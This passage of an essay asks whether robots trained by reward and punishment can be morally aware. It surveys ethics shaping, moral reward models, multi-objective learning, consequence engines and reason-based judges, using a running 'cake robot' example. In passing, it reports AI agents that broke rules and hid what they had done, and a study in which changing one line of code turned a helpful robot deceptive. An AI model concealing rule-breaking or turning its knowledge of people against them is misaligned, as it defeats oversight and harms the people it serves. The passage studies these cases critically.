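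Smids makes a related objection to Danaher. When a dog screams and shrinks away from a blow, people infer that it feels pain because pain is the best explanation. But then anything that affects which explanation is best should count, including how and why someone built the robot. If a company made its robot whimper because whimpering sells, pain is no longer the best explanation of the whimper. Smids also imagines a robot animal that looks for food like a hamster, roars like a lion when hit and wags its tail like a dog. It doesn't closely resemble any real animal, but if a robot dog with the same processing capacities has moral status, this robot must have it too. The inference therefore can't rest on similarity to a known animal.

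Danaher counts brain activity as behaviour because scanners can observe it. By that standard, a robot's value estimates are also behaviour. The cake robot's estimates contain a negative number but nothing that represents the child. Under the broad form of ethical behaviourism, such evidence could therefore count against a robot even if it acts well.

### Adding a moral term to the reward

The working policy does not need to settle any of this. It needs methods that produce good behaviour, and the simplest is to add a moral term H to the task reward R:

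total reward = R(s, a) + H(s, a)

The hard part is finding H. Nobody can list every wrong move in advance, so Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed deriving it from records of ordinary human behaviour, on the assumption that most people behave ethically whatever they happen to be doing. From the records, their method estimates how likely people are to take each action in each situation. It then compares people with the learner:

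- H = −cₙD if the learner is likelier than people to take the action, and people almost never take it
- H = +cₚD if the learner is less likely than people to take the action, and people usually take it
- H = 0 otherwise

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learner's probabilities are from people's and is zero when they match. The weights cₙ and cₚ set the strength of the penalty and the bonus.

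In one test, a simulated robot crosses a room of 10 by 10 squares to fetch milk. It receives 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for every other step. The room contains 16 babies, five of them crying, but they do not affect the task reward. With ethics shaping, the robot ran into fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, and it learned to reach the milk about as quickly as before. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people in the records, because it learned to plan its route past crying ones. Wu and Lin generated those records from a random walk that avoided quiet babies and comforted adjacent crying ones with a probability of 0.95.

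The room has 48,620 shortest routes to the milk, so a considerate route need not be a longer one. A driving task involved more conflict, since the car sometimes had to choose between hitting an injured cat and hitting another car. Shaping greatly reduced the number of cats hit, with no significant difference in collisions.

In the cake example, the robot could return to its old habit because the penalty shrinks as its behaviour improves. Suppose people take someone else's saved cake 5% of the time, the robot takes it 80% of the time, and cₙ is 5. D is then about 1.9 and the penalty about 9.5, so clearing the plate brings −4.5 instead of +5. Once the robot takes the cake only 10% of the time, D is about 0.02 and the penalty 0.1, so clearing the plate brings +4.9 again. The method also treats what people rarely do as wrong, so it might punish unusual kindness along with cruelty.

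Other researchers write the moral part of the reward by hand. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) gave simulated learners rewards based on consequences, norms or virtues and paired them in three games, including the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A selfish player does better by defecting in any single round. A utilitarian reward adds both players' points together, so a learner gets 6 for mutual cooperation and only 4 for exploiting a cooperator.

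Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used such rewards to train a language model to play the game. Their duty-based reward ignores the payoffs:

R = −3 if the player defects after the other player has cooperated, and 0 otherwise

The trained model kept to this norm nearly 100% of the time. Moral rewards also made a model unlearn a selfish strategy. The duty-based reward works only through anticipated punishment, because keeping the norm earns nothing. This evidence comes from a language model choosing between two moves, and *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to prove that the training generalises. A robot at the supper table would first have to work out which of its movements count as defecting.

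### A second reward from a comic strip

A robot in a home can take far more than two actions, so a designer might prefer a moral reward that works for any action someone can describe. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, based theirs on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American comic strip that teaches children manners. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the strip is in effect a set of labelled examples, as *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) points out. A model trained on it gives a described action one score for proper behaviour and another for improper behaviour. The model reached up to 90% accuracy on the strip, and 83% and 85% on two other collections of text. It serves as a reward model, although its standard comes from the strip's picture of a well-behaved Western child.

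Al Nahian and colleagues tried three ways of using the scores. One learner received the task reward multiplied by the proper score. Another received the task reward multiplied by the difference between the two scores:

reward = task reward × (proper score − improper score)

The third method, policy shaping, multiplied the learner's preference for each available action by that same difference each time the learner had to choose. It did not change the reward.

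The researchers compared the methods in small worlds described in text. In one, a superhero had to stop a bank robbery, and the violent route was shorter than the peaceful one. A learner with only the task reward came to favour violence, while the two learners with altered rewards almost always took the peaceful route. In another world, a post office clerk stamped forms and lost the reward for one form each time it helped someone. The clerks trained with altered rewards hardly helped anyone. Al Nahian and colleagues think the moral reward was too small to make up for the lost forms. The formula may be another reason, because a score that multiplies the task reward adds nothing to an act that earns no task reward. Policy shaping produced a helpful clerk, but that clerk earned only about 40% of the best task score.

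The scores were often strange. Across several phrasings, "annoy teammates" scored an average of 0.345 for proper and 0.218 for improper. Making fun of others and shooting the robbers were also rated more proper than improper, while walking south was rated improper. The wording could also change what the learner did. With two sets of phrasings the superhero strongly preferred peaceful actions, but with a third it mixed peaceful and violent ones.

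This is a serious problem for a robot, because something has to describe the scene before the model can score it. "The robot clears a plate" and "the robot throws away the child's cake" may describe the same movement, and choosing between those descriptions requires most of the moral judgement. Al Nahian (2023), in *Practical AI Value Alignment Using Stories*, later trained models on the strip's pictures as well as its text, and to identify which norm was at stake. This partly addresses the problem, though a drawn comic panel is much easier to interpret than a cluttered table.

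### When values do not share a scale

In all these methods, the moral term and the task reward influence the same choice, so a large enough task reward may still outweigh the moral term. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the values separate by giving the learner a list of rewards instead of a single number.

Suppose the robot can put the cake in the bin, leave the plate alone, or put the cake in the fridge and then clear the plate, which takes one step longer. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three options are worth (5, −9), (0, 0) and (4.5, 0), where the first number is tidiness and the second is consideration. One option "Pareto-dominates" another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025, *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*). The fridge dominates leaving the plate, so the robot can rule out leaving the plate without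 anyone deciding how much tidiness is worth. Neither the fridge nor the bin dominates the other.

A designer could now set a minimum for consideration, say −1, which would rule out the bin however large the manufacturer's reward for cleared plates. Or the designer could give consideration a weight w and add up the values. The fridge then scores higher than the bin if 4.5 is more than 5 − 9w, which is true for any weight above about 0.06. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) turns this kind of calculation into an algorithm that finds a weight guaranteeing that the ethical policy is also the most rewarding, provided the designer has already defined what is ethical.

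People disagree about that definition, and Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, designed learners to act on several moral theories at once. Each theory has a credence C, the degree of belief that the designer or a group of people has in it, and assigns a score W to each action. The obvious approach is to add the scores:

R = C₁W₁ + C₂W₂ + …

But there is no agreed rate of exchange between a utilitarian's units of harm and a broken duty, and under this formula a theory gains influence simply by using bigger numbers. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore also tried variance voting, which puts the theories on an equal footing before adding them. The learner picks the action with the highest total of

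Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

where Qᵢ is the value of the action according to theory i, μᵢ is the average over the available actions, and σᵢ measures how widely that theory's values spread.

One of their tests adapts the trolley problem, a standard thought experiment in ethics. In this example, a runaway trolley is about to hit five people. The agent can do nothing, divert the trolley towards two others, or push a large man into its path. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the duty-based theory counts only harm the agent causes and treats pushing as especially bad. With equal credence in the two theories, and the rescaling applied only to this decision, the sums are as follows.

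| Option | Utilitarian value (rescaled) | Duty-based value (rescaled) | Average of rescaled values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −5 (−1.37) | 0 (+0.98) | −0.20 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 (+0.39) | −1 (+0.39) | +0.39 |
| Push the man | −1 (+0.98) | −4 (−1.37) | −0.20 |

The agent diverts the trolley, a compromise that neither theory ranks first. Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agents did the same when the two credences were similar. Under another method, Nash voting, a separate learner for each theory spends a fixed budget of votes. The option ranked first by the theory with slightly more credence won every time, so the agents almost never diverted the trolley.

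Variance voting can change its choice when an option that no theory favours is added. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option that both theories rate as the worst available, and in many cases this switched the agent from diverting a trolley to doing nothing. The option widened the spread of the utilitarian values far more than that of the duty-based ones, so dividing by the spread weakened the utilitarian vote on everything else. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that voting methods of this kind can't avoid every such defect. "Reliable moral behaviour" is therefore less neutral than it sounds, because engineers have to decide whose morality the robot will follow and how to settle conflicts. A robot given credences of 0.5 in the two theories is not itself unsure which is right.

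### A guilt variable and a simulator

Some engineers would rather take options away from a robot than outweigh them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam built an "ethical adaptor" for simulated military robots, which Arkin, in *Moral Emotions for Robots*, describes as based on a mathematical model of guilt from psychology. In their design, a guilt variable rises when an attack causes more damage than the robot expected. Every class of weapon has a threshold:

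if guilt > threshold, remove that class of weapon from the available options

At the highest threshold, the robot loses all its weapons. Arkin reports that the adaptor worked in simulation, and hopes to extend the approach to compassion and remorse in robots that look after children or elderly people.

A household version might add 1 to the guilt variable for every upset child and, once it reached 2, stop the robot from clearing any plate with food on it. No reward for tidiness could override this ban. The ban is blunt, because the robot would then also leave leftovers that nobody wants. Like learning from scoldings, the guilt variable has no effect until someone has been harmed.

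Alan Winfield's consequence engine avoids that delay by simulating each available action before the robot acts. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a version that scores each outcome 0 for anyone who is safe, 4 for anyone in a collision and 10 for anyone who falls into a hole. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot continues its task. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human, even if that means bumping into them.

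Winfield and colleagues tested the idea on small wheeled robots, some of which played humans heading for a hole. Another robot, the rescuer, could save a "human" by getting close enough to set off its automatic collision avoidance. With one "human", the rescuer succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs, including both in 9%, and neither in about 42%. The results depended on noise, on which "human" moved first and on whether the rescuer had time to reach both. Because adding a second "human" made the rescuer fail so often, we should be cautious about calling a robot reliable after tests in a single scenario.

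The learned robot lost three pieces of cake before it changed its behaviour. A consequence engine could save the first piece, provided its simulator predicted that the child would be upset and its designer had scored that as bad. The engine is also easier to check than a trained network. Dennis and colleagues rebuilt it in a five-by-five grid and ran a model checker, a program that examines every course events could take. They could not prove that no human would ever fall into the hole, because it sometimes lay between the robot and the human. They did prove that if the robot believed a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, it would never believe that this human had fallen in. The proof sets a higher standard of reliability than any success rate, but it covers only a tiny world and assumes that the robot's perceptions are correct.

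### One changed line

A proof also covers only the program that someone checked. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how little it takes to change such a program for the worse. They used two NAO humanoids, each 60 centimetres tall, in a version of the shell game, in which a player has to guess which cup hides a ball. One robot played the human, who had to walk to one of two spots on the floor without knowing which was correct. The other was an assistant that did know. About once a second, the assistant predicted the results of five options: doing nothing, going to either spot, or pointing to either spot. It calculated how desirable each result was for the human and for itself, and a single line of code turned these into the final score q:

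- helpful: q = desirability for the human
- competitive: q = desirability for the robot
- aggressive: q = −(desirability for the human)

The helpful assistant waved its arms to redirect a human who was heading for the wrong spot. With the second line in place, it went to the correct spot itself and ignored the human. With the third, it directed a human who was on the right track towards the wrong spot, and did nothing if the human was already heading for the wrong spot. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building an ethical robot also makes it easier to build an unethical one, because a robot needs information about what is good for people to help them, and can use the same information to hurt them.

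Defenders of the behavioural view can point out that any capable agent's abilities can be used for harm, as a poisoner could use a doctor's training. Learned values have the same problem, since a robot that got +10 for a child's distress instead of −10 would learn to seek out saved cake. Defenders can also define "reliable" to include resistance to tampering. Vanderelst and Winfield consider making robots confirm their ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check fails, but they doubt that this would stop a determined hacker. They favour legislation and argue that people are always responsible for a robot's behaviour.

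That last point supports the working policy, because if people remain responsible, they need robots they can test, secure and correct, but do not need them to be morally aware. It does not support the bolder version. The helpful and aggressive assistants made the same predictions about the human and noticed the same things, so they were equally aware in the sense of noticing what affects others. Nothing in either assistant would have resisted changing it into the other.

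### Training lasting dispositions

In December 2025, Ghasemi and Crowley criticised both main approaches to ethical reinforcement learning. They argue that rules written in advance fail in ambiguous or changing situations and don't build lasting habits. A single reward, they say, hides the trade-offs between values and encourages the learner to exploit differences between the reward and what it is meant to represent. They propose training virtues instead, meaning stable dispositions that persist when incentives, partners or circumstances change. A tester would reverse the incentives or swap the robot's partner and measure how much of the disposition survived. This standard requires the robot to internalise the virtue, so it is stricter than asking whether the robot behaved well in the conditions it trained in.

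The plan has four parts. Robots would learn socially, from imperfect examples of good behaviour. They would have separate rewards for separate values, with limits on harm. Training would steer them towards a template of virtuous behaviour. Designers would draw on a wider range of traditions, including Confucian, Daoist and Persian ethics, and say openly which values they had chosen.

The template is the most definite of these proposals, and earlier researchers had already tried it. The learner maximises

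expected reward − λL

where L is the average squared difference between the learner's action probabilities and the template's, and λ (lambda) sets how much that difference costs. In a simulation inspired by *Papers, Please*, a video game about a border inspector, a higher λ brought the learner's rate of virtuous actions closer to the template's.

Suppose the caregiver has moved out and nobody scolds the cake robot any more. Taking the cake is now worth +5, leaving it is worth 0, and the template never takes it. If the robot takes the cake with probability p, then L is p², and the total 5p − λp² is highest when p = 5/(2λ). With λ at 5, the robot takes the cake on half of all evenings. With λ at 50, it does so on only 5%. So the disposition lasts after the scolding stops, unlike the simple learned values. But if the manufacturer doubles the reward for a cleared plate, the 5% becomes 10%, because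 the penalty for departing from the template is just one term in the total. Ghasemi and Crowley, who ran no experiments, ask whether any of these methods can avoid turning moral guidance back into a single number. If none can, they suggest, the limitation may lie in standard reinforcement learning itself.

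## The view that morality requires acting for reasons, not from fear of punishment

A robot whose good habits survived every change of incentive would satisfy the behavioural view. It might still fail by the standard of the reasons view, which concerns why the robot leaves the cake and not how often. The argument has four steps:

1. A moral agent leaves the cake because taking it would wrong the child who is saving it.
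2. A robot that responds to anticipated punishment leaves the cake because of what would happen to the robot.
3. An act is moral only if the agent does it because of what makes it right.
4. So the robot's conduct matches morality without being moral.

Supporters of the behavioural view reject step 3 because the child gets the cake either way. Step 2 is a claim about how the robot works, and it is true of only some designs.

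### Right acts, wrong reasons

The best-known example comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper charges everyone, including children, the same price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant thought that the shopkeeper acts in conformity with duty but not from duty, and that his honesty therefore has no moral worth. He does nothing wrong, but he would lose his reason for being honest if he could cheat a child without anyone finding out.

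Kant thought that people who help others purely out of sympathy deserve praise, but that their help has no moral worth. The reasons view can be less strict than Kant's, requiring only that the agent respond to something about the child and not just to consequences for itself.

The cake robot resembles the shopkeeper because it is scolded only if the caregiver finds out. If it could push the cake to the bottom of the bin, where nobody looks, clearing the plate would be worth +5 again. The bioethicist Larry Churchill sees this pattern in recent reports of AI agents that broke rules and then hid what they had done. In *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?* (2026), he argues that any moral awareness these agents had was based on reward and punishment, the most elementary form of moral motivation. However, the agents were software, not household robots, and their concealment is only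 limited evidence that they were trying to avoid a penalty, because training may have rewarded concealment directly.

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg measured moral development by the reasons people gave for their moral judgments, not by the judgments themselves. From the 1950s he asked children and adolescents about dilemmas such as whether Heinz should steal a drug that he can't afford and that might save his dying wife. At the first of Kohlberg's six stages, obedience to avoid punishment, a child might say that Heinz shouldn't steal because he would go to prison. At later stages people appeal to fair exchange, other people's approval, law and order, a social contract and finally universal principles.

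A child at Kohlberg's first stage already has an idea of wrongness and takes punishment as a sign that the act was wrong. The cake robot has only a negative estimate (−0.125) of the reward for taking the cake, so it doesn't belong at that stage.

The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that moral understanding is a set of abilities. Someone who understands why taking the cake is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in their own words, and work out from the facts that it is wrong. They can also do this in a similar case, such as one involving a half-finished drawing that the child has left on the table. A person who merely takes a trustworthy friend's word that an act is wrong may know that it is wrong without having these abilities. By this standard, a caregiver could give a robot a lot of correct moral information without giving it moral understanding.

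### Machines in serious roles

Reasons may matter more when the stakes are higher. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that nobody can write moral judgement down as a complete list of rules, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes get it wrong. The second is that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, which would be a problem even if it never made a mistake. They imagine a racist who joins the army of a country that is defending itself and, out of hatred, kills only enemy soldiers whom he may lawfully kill. His conduct is faultless, but there still seems to be something wrong with sending him. A sociopath who felt neither hatred nor concern would be more like the machine, which does not act for reasons at all, good or bad.

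The example is persuasive partly because killing people calls for a serious reason. Few people would think a robot's reason for leaving a piece of cake mattered in the same way. Purves and colleagues accepted that their objections might also count against civilian machines, though they hoped not.

Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, think that a calculating machine lacks intention. If a robot's rules covered only the immediate effects of its actions, it could arrange for someone to die a week later without breaking any of them. A rule against intending harm would cover the delayed death, but then engineers would have to explain what it means for a robot to intend something. The cake robot has a similar problem with time, because it gives less weight to a later scolding even though the wrong to the child is just as great.

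Sparrow (2021) makes a more sweeping objection in *Why machines cannot be moral*. Following Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not just for anyone in that situation, and that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. Advice about forgiving a betrayal, for example, carries more weight from someone who has had to do it. Machines have no such lives, so on this account engineers could produce only a shallow imitation of ethics. This is plausible for decisions about a marriage or a dying parent, but less so for the cake, which everyone in the kitchen has the same reason to leave alone.

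Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, reviewed robots and programs that their makers had called ethical and found that each worked only in a narrow domain. In one example, a character in a simulated pharmacy received a reward for every step that matched a sequence learned from stories and a punishment for any other step. It learned not to steal the medicine. On the view that morality requires acting for reasons, the character still had no grasp of what is wrong with stealing, because it had learned only that stealing was not the next step in the story.

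Sharkey thinks that many such systems address safety, not ethics. A cash machine raises no moral question when it pays out the right amount, because that amount is not in doubt. A robot needs moral competence when a situation is ambiguous and it has to interpret what people are doing. A robot nanny has to judge when to praise a child and when to stop one, and even a robot bartender has to decide whom to refuse. Sharkey argues that robots lack the understanding these roles require, and that the responsible course is to keep robots out of them.

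Part of this case is out of date. Sharkey wrote that no artificial system came anywhere near human moral competence, a large part of which is the ability to talk about norms and explain decisions. Language models now do both, although a robot that runs on one may still misjudge the situation it is in. Sharkey also warned that people who call a robot ethical may start to blame it for decisions that its makers and owners should answer for, a risk that doesn't depend on the state of the technology.

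### Children also start with sanctions

On the developmental view, a robot that starts with punishment might still come to act for moral reasons, since many children who start with scoldings grow into adults who do. Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts, as builders learn by building.

Aristotle also saw that a person can do just acts without being just, as someone can write a grammatical sentence by copying it. He thought a just person also knows what they are doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a settled character. Habituation is supposed to lead people from copying just acts to choosing them in this way, and the reply needs an account of how.

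Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, doubts that sanctions alone can teach someone to act for moral reasons. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. If the friend finds out and resents it, the man has a new reason to keep promises, which is to avoid his friend's anger. But breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out. Blame therefore adds a second reason to the moral one, and may even distract from it. People also rarely ask someone who has behaved well why they did so, so they praise those who acted out of calculation as well as those who acted out of consideration.

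Gogoshin nevertheless thinks that sanctions are necessary, since they teach children which acts count as wrong and give them practice at self-control. But people who come to act for moral reasons probably do so because of other things, such as explanations, a good upbringing and favourable circumstances. Most people who hold the reasons view would resist Gogoshin's further conclusion that, because praise and blame depend only on conduct, anyone who can reliably follow moral norms is morally responsible, and a robot that could do so would belong to the moral community. The robot would not be morally autonomous, but many adults may not be either.

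Supporters of the reasons view can accept that adults often behave well for poor reasons, because they need to claim only that adults can act for better ones. A child who leaves the cake alone because she fears punishment can also be told that her brother has been looking forward to it all day, and she can come to care about that. The cake robot's learning rule cannot use such an explanation, because it only takes in a number and adjusts an estimate. More scoldings would make the estimate more accurate, but it would still not be about the child.

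The habituation reply therefore works only for a robot whose training changes what it responds to. Even then, the change might not be for the better. Churchill thinks moral growth in AI is possible, but sees no reason to expect AI to develop people's best qualities rather than their greed.

### Reward as cause and reward as aim

Another reply is that punishment can shape an agent's dispositions without the agent acting to avoid punishment. Evolution favoured parents who cared for their children because those parents left more descendants, but a father comforting his daughter isn't thinking about descendants. Similarly, past scoldings might explain why a robot leaves the cake alone without being its reason for doing so.

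Whether this is true depends on the design. A value-learning robot compares predictions of reward, and it leaves the cake because the prediction for taking it is lower. Other robots learn a policy directly and store only how likely they are to take each action. In a simple version of this method, one number θ (theta) sets the probability p of taking the cake:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

Each time the robot takes the cake, it adjusts the number according to the total discounted reward G that followed:

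θ ← θ + αG(1 − p)

At first θ is 0, so the robot takes the cake half the time. Taking it brings the same total of −4 as before. With a learning rate of 0.5, the probability of taking the cake drops to 27% after the first scolding, 8% after the second and about 1% after the third. Leaving the cake brings a total of 0, so θ stays the same.

The robot's final θ of about −4.3 is not a prediction of punishment. If the caregiver's scoldings and the manufacturer's rewards were all doubled and the learning rate halved, θ would be the same, whereas a value estimate would settle at −8 instead of −4. After training, the policy robot does not represent any reward. Many training methods use value estimates to improve a policy, but the finished robot can run the policy without them.

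The designs differ in what the robot would do if it received reliable information that the caregiver was away for the week:

| Design | What the robot uses to choose | What it does that evening |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | A forecast of what will follow, including any scolding | Takes the cake |
| Model-free, with value estimates | Stored predictions of future reward | Leaves the cake |
| Policy only | A stored tendency | Almost always leaves the cake |

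The model-based robot fits step 2 of the argument best. It leaves the cake alone to avoid a scolding, and has no reason to do so when no scolding is coming. The model-free robot also chooses by predicted reward, though its prediction is now out of date. Step 2 is false of the policy robot, which isn't trying to avoid anything.

But this does not make the policy robot moral. It resembles the sociopathic soldier more than the racist one, since it has neither a selfish nor a moral reason for leaving the cake. θ contains nothing about the child. A larger policy could take in more of the scene. Training might then make it sensitive to signs that someone is saving the food, or equally to the caregiver's presence, if the scoldings came only when the caregiver was in the room. So the reply shows that training by punishment does not always produce an agent that aims to avoid punishment, but it does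 not show what a trained robot responds to instead.

### Animals that do not reflect

Mark Rowlands argued in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012) that acting for a moral reason does not require thinking about the reason and endorsing it. That requirement would exclude most robots, but also small children. He calls an animal a moral subject if moral reasons sometimes motivate it. A dog that comforts a crying child because the child is upset could be a moral subject even if it can't ask itself whether comforting is right. Responsibility is a separate question, and Rowlands does not claim that the dog deserves praise.

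Many philosophers argue that an agent who cannot reflect on its motives has no control over them. Rowlands answers that reflection doesn't solve this problem, because it also happens in the mind, and we can ask what gives a person control over the reflection itself.

The dispute is still open. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Animal Normativity*, Fitzpatrick (2026) reports growing interest in moral agency among animals, while some philosophers still hold that morality sets humans apart. Fitzpatrick notes that the debate depends on concepts as much as on facts about animals. Two researchers could agree on everything the dog does and still disagree about whether it acts for a moral reason.

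Rowlands's argument is useful for robots because it allows an agent to act for a reason without having a theory of it, though the reason must concern someone else. The monkeys that went hungry rather than shock another monkey would meet this condition only if they were responding to its pain and not just to its shrieks. Experimenters could try to separate these explanations by muffling the shrieks. The cake robot fails the condition for the same reason as a monkey that only disliked the noise. A model-based robot that left the cake because it predicted the child's disappointment would come closer. But Rowlands's animals act from emotions, and the feeling view concerns whether a robot would also need to feel something.

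### A judge who gives reasons

Some engineers have tried to build reasons into reinforcement learning. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that an agent that chooses only by expected reward can't justify what it does, because it could cite only a number. Their design adds a "moral judge", whose corrections give the agent reasons. Lisa Dargasz built and tested a version in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*.

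In the cake example, the robot might already have the rule "someone is saving this food, so don't throw it away". A week later the cake is mouldy, and the robot leaves it on the table. The caregiver tells the robot that it should have thrown the cake out because it is mouldy. The robot adds the rule "this food is mouldy, so throw it away" and ranks it above the first rule. The next time someone is saving food that has gone mouldy, the robot can't satisfy both rules, so it follows the higher one. Without a ranking, it would have picked one of the two at random.

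Obligations then limit the learner in one of two ways. If the obligation is to achieve something, such as rescuing a person, a separate network trained for that task takes control. If the obligation is only to avoid something, a filter removes the actions that would violate it:

allowed actions = actions that are safe under every rule in force

The robot chooses, from the actions that pass the filter, the one that best serves its ordinary task. As with Arkin's guilt variable, no reward for a cleared plate could override that filter.

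Dargasz tested the design in a simulated seven-by-seven grid, where the agent delivers a package across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the water, and the agent can knock someone off the bridge by walking into them. A simple program, acting as the judge, taught the agent not to push people, to rescue anyone in the water, and to put rescue first when the two conflicted. For comparison, Dargasz trained a second agent on a weighted sum of rewards for delivering, rescuing and not pushing. Each agent then went through 1,000 test runs.

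| Result in 1,000 runs | Agent with reasons | Agent with weighted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The agent with weighted rewards did better than the agent with reasons. It had learned that a drowning person could survive a short delay, so it waited for the bridge to clear. It had also learned where people fell in and went there in advance. The agent with reasons pushed people in exactly the 44 runs where its obligations conflicted, as the judge had taught it to do.

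Dargasz argues that the better score came from learning the peculiarities of one small world. When the dangerous spot moved from the shore to the bridge, the agent with weighted rewards made only 61 rescues in the 791 runs where someone needed rescuing. The agent with reasons also did badly, making 99 rescues in 396 such runs. It still identified the obligation to rescue, but its rescue network kept steering it to the old spot. Retraining that network solved the problem, whereas the agent with weighted rewards needed a new weighting and complete retraining. Separating reasons from skills made the agent easier to repair but not reliable in new surroundings.

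Dargasz then tested the design in a harder setting, where drowning was a matter of chance and every run began with a conflict. With a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent made 761 rescues in 1,000 runs and pushed 456 people off the bridge. With a 30% chance, it made only 413 rescues and pushed 450 people. It kept pushing people off to attempt rescues that would probably fail, because its rules are based on facts, not probabilities. Dargasz thinks that ignoring probabilities protects against sudden changes in behaviour, but is also a serious limitation.

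### Whether this answers the objection

The design answers part of the argument. The agent waits at the bridge because a rule connects the person in front of it with an obligation, not because it predicts punishment. The judge's corrections aren't penalties either, since they change the rules rather than the reward. Reward is still used to train the agent's skills, but the agent doesn't wait to avoid losing reward. Dargasz trained one network to find the action most likely to push someone off the bridge, and the agent uses that network to rule the action out.

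The objection also applies to the simulation, which gives the agent a list of the morally relevant facts. A robot in a kitchen would have to notice them itself. The agent falls short of Hills's standard too. It can apply its rule wherever the listed fact holds and name that fact as its reason, but it can't work out that a half-finished drawing deserves the same care as a saved piece of cake. A caregiver would have to teach it that separately.

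Sparrow's objection applies especially strongly here. Dargasz sees it as a strength that the same facts always lead to the same obligations, while Sparrow thinks that two people facing the same facts may face different moral problems. Consistency would probably suit a family that wants a predictable robot, but it would be less welcome if the robot were advising them on whether to move a grandmother into a care home.

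The agent also cannot question the judge. Baum and colleagues distinguish actions supported by the agent's own reasons from actions supported by the reasons that really exist, and the design guarantees only the former. Dargasz proposes involving ethicists and starting the agent with some widely accepted reasons. Disagreement would still be a problem, because the published procedure adds rankings but never removes any. Two caregivers who corrected the robot in opposite directions would leave it with two rules, each ranked above the other. If a judge taught the agent that a person's presence on the bridge is a reason to push them, the agent would push people and correctly name the fact it was acting on.

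## The view that moral awareness requires feeling

An agent that names its reasons correctly, as Dargasz's does, may still not care about anyone. On the feeling view, caring about people requires sentience. The cake robot lacks sentience, so the scolding doesn't hurt it and the child's disappointment doesn't trouble it. Punishment can still teach the robot to avoid an act, but on this view it can't teach concern for the person the act would harm.

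### Moral zombies

Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a zombie could not be a moral agent. It would give to charity, protect vulnerable people and insult its neighbours, but it would feel no pity or remorse. Véliz also argues that algorithms and robots resemble zombies in some of what they do, since they make decisions that affect people but feel nothing.

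The argument depends on what it takes to act for a moral reason. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back. Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason, since it has never felt pain. A robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction, because it doesn't know what aching arms feel like and has no desire to relieve them. Its values are at most items on a list, with numbers for their importance. The same is true of Arkin and Ulam's guilt variable and the cake robot's estimates. Véliz concludes that Moor's explicit ethical agents, the limited kind he advised engineers to work on, are not a separate category, because a machine that could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately would have to be sentient, and so would be a full ethical agent.

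The most disputable premise is that understanding someone's pain requires having felt pain. Véliz allows that a person who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour, because other pains give some idea of it. But people with congenital analgesia never feel physical pain, and it would be strange to say that they can't understand why hitting someone is wrong. Véliz could reply that they know fear and grief. If grief can stand in for physical pain, however, one's own experience need only loosely resemble what the other person feels, and it becomes harder to explain why detailed knowledge of pain, gathered entirely from human descriptions, could never be enough.

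Véliz also points to psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but show no guilt or sympathy. This is good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't produce moral concern. It is weaker evidence about sentience, because psychopaths are sentient. Véliz accepts this and claims only that sentience is necessary, as the basis for emotions such as guilt. Some research links callousness to a higher tolerance of pain, but a correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

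Véliz wrote that people can only program an algorithm and cannot persuade it with good reasons. That contrast is out of date. Language models now often change what they do when a user gives them a reason, and a robot running on one might put the cake plate back after being told whose it was. This evidence comes from language models rather than robots, and Véliz could answer that the reason acted as one more instruction. The disagreement would then be about whether anything matters to the machine. Some researchers hope to make things matter to it by giving it a different kind of body.

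### A body with something to lose

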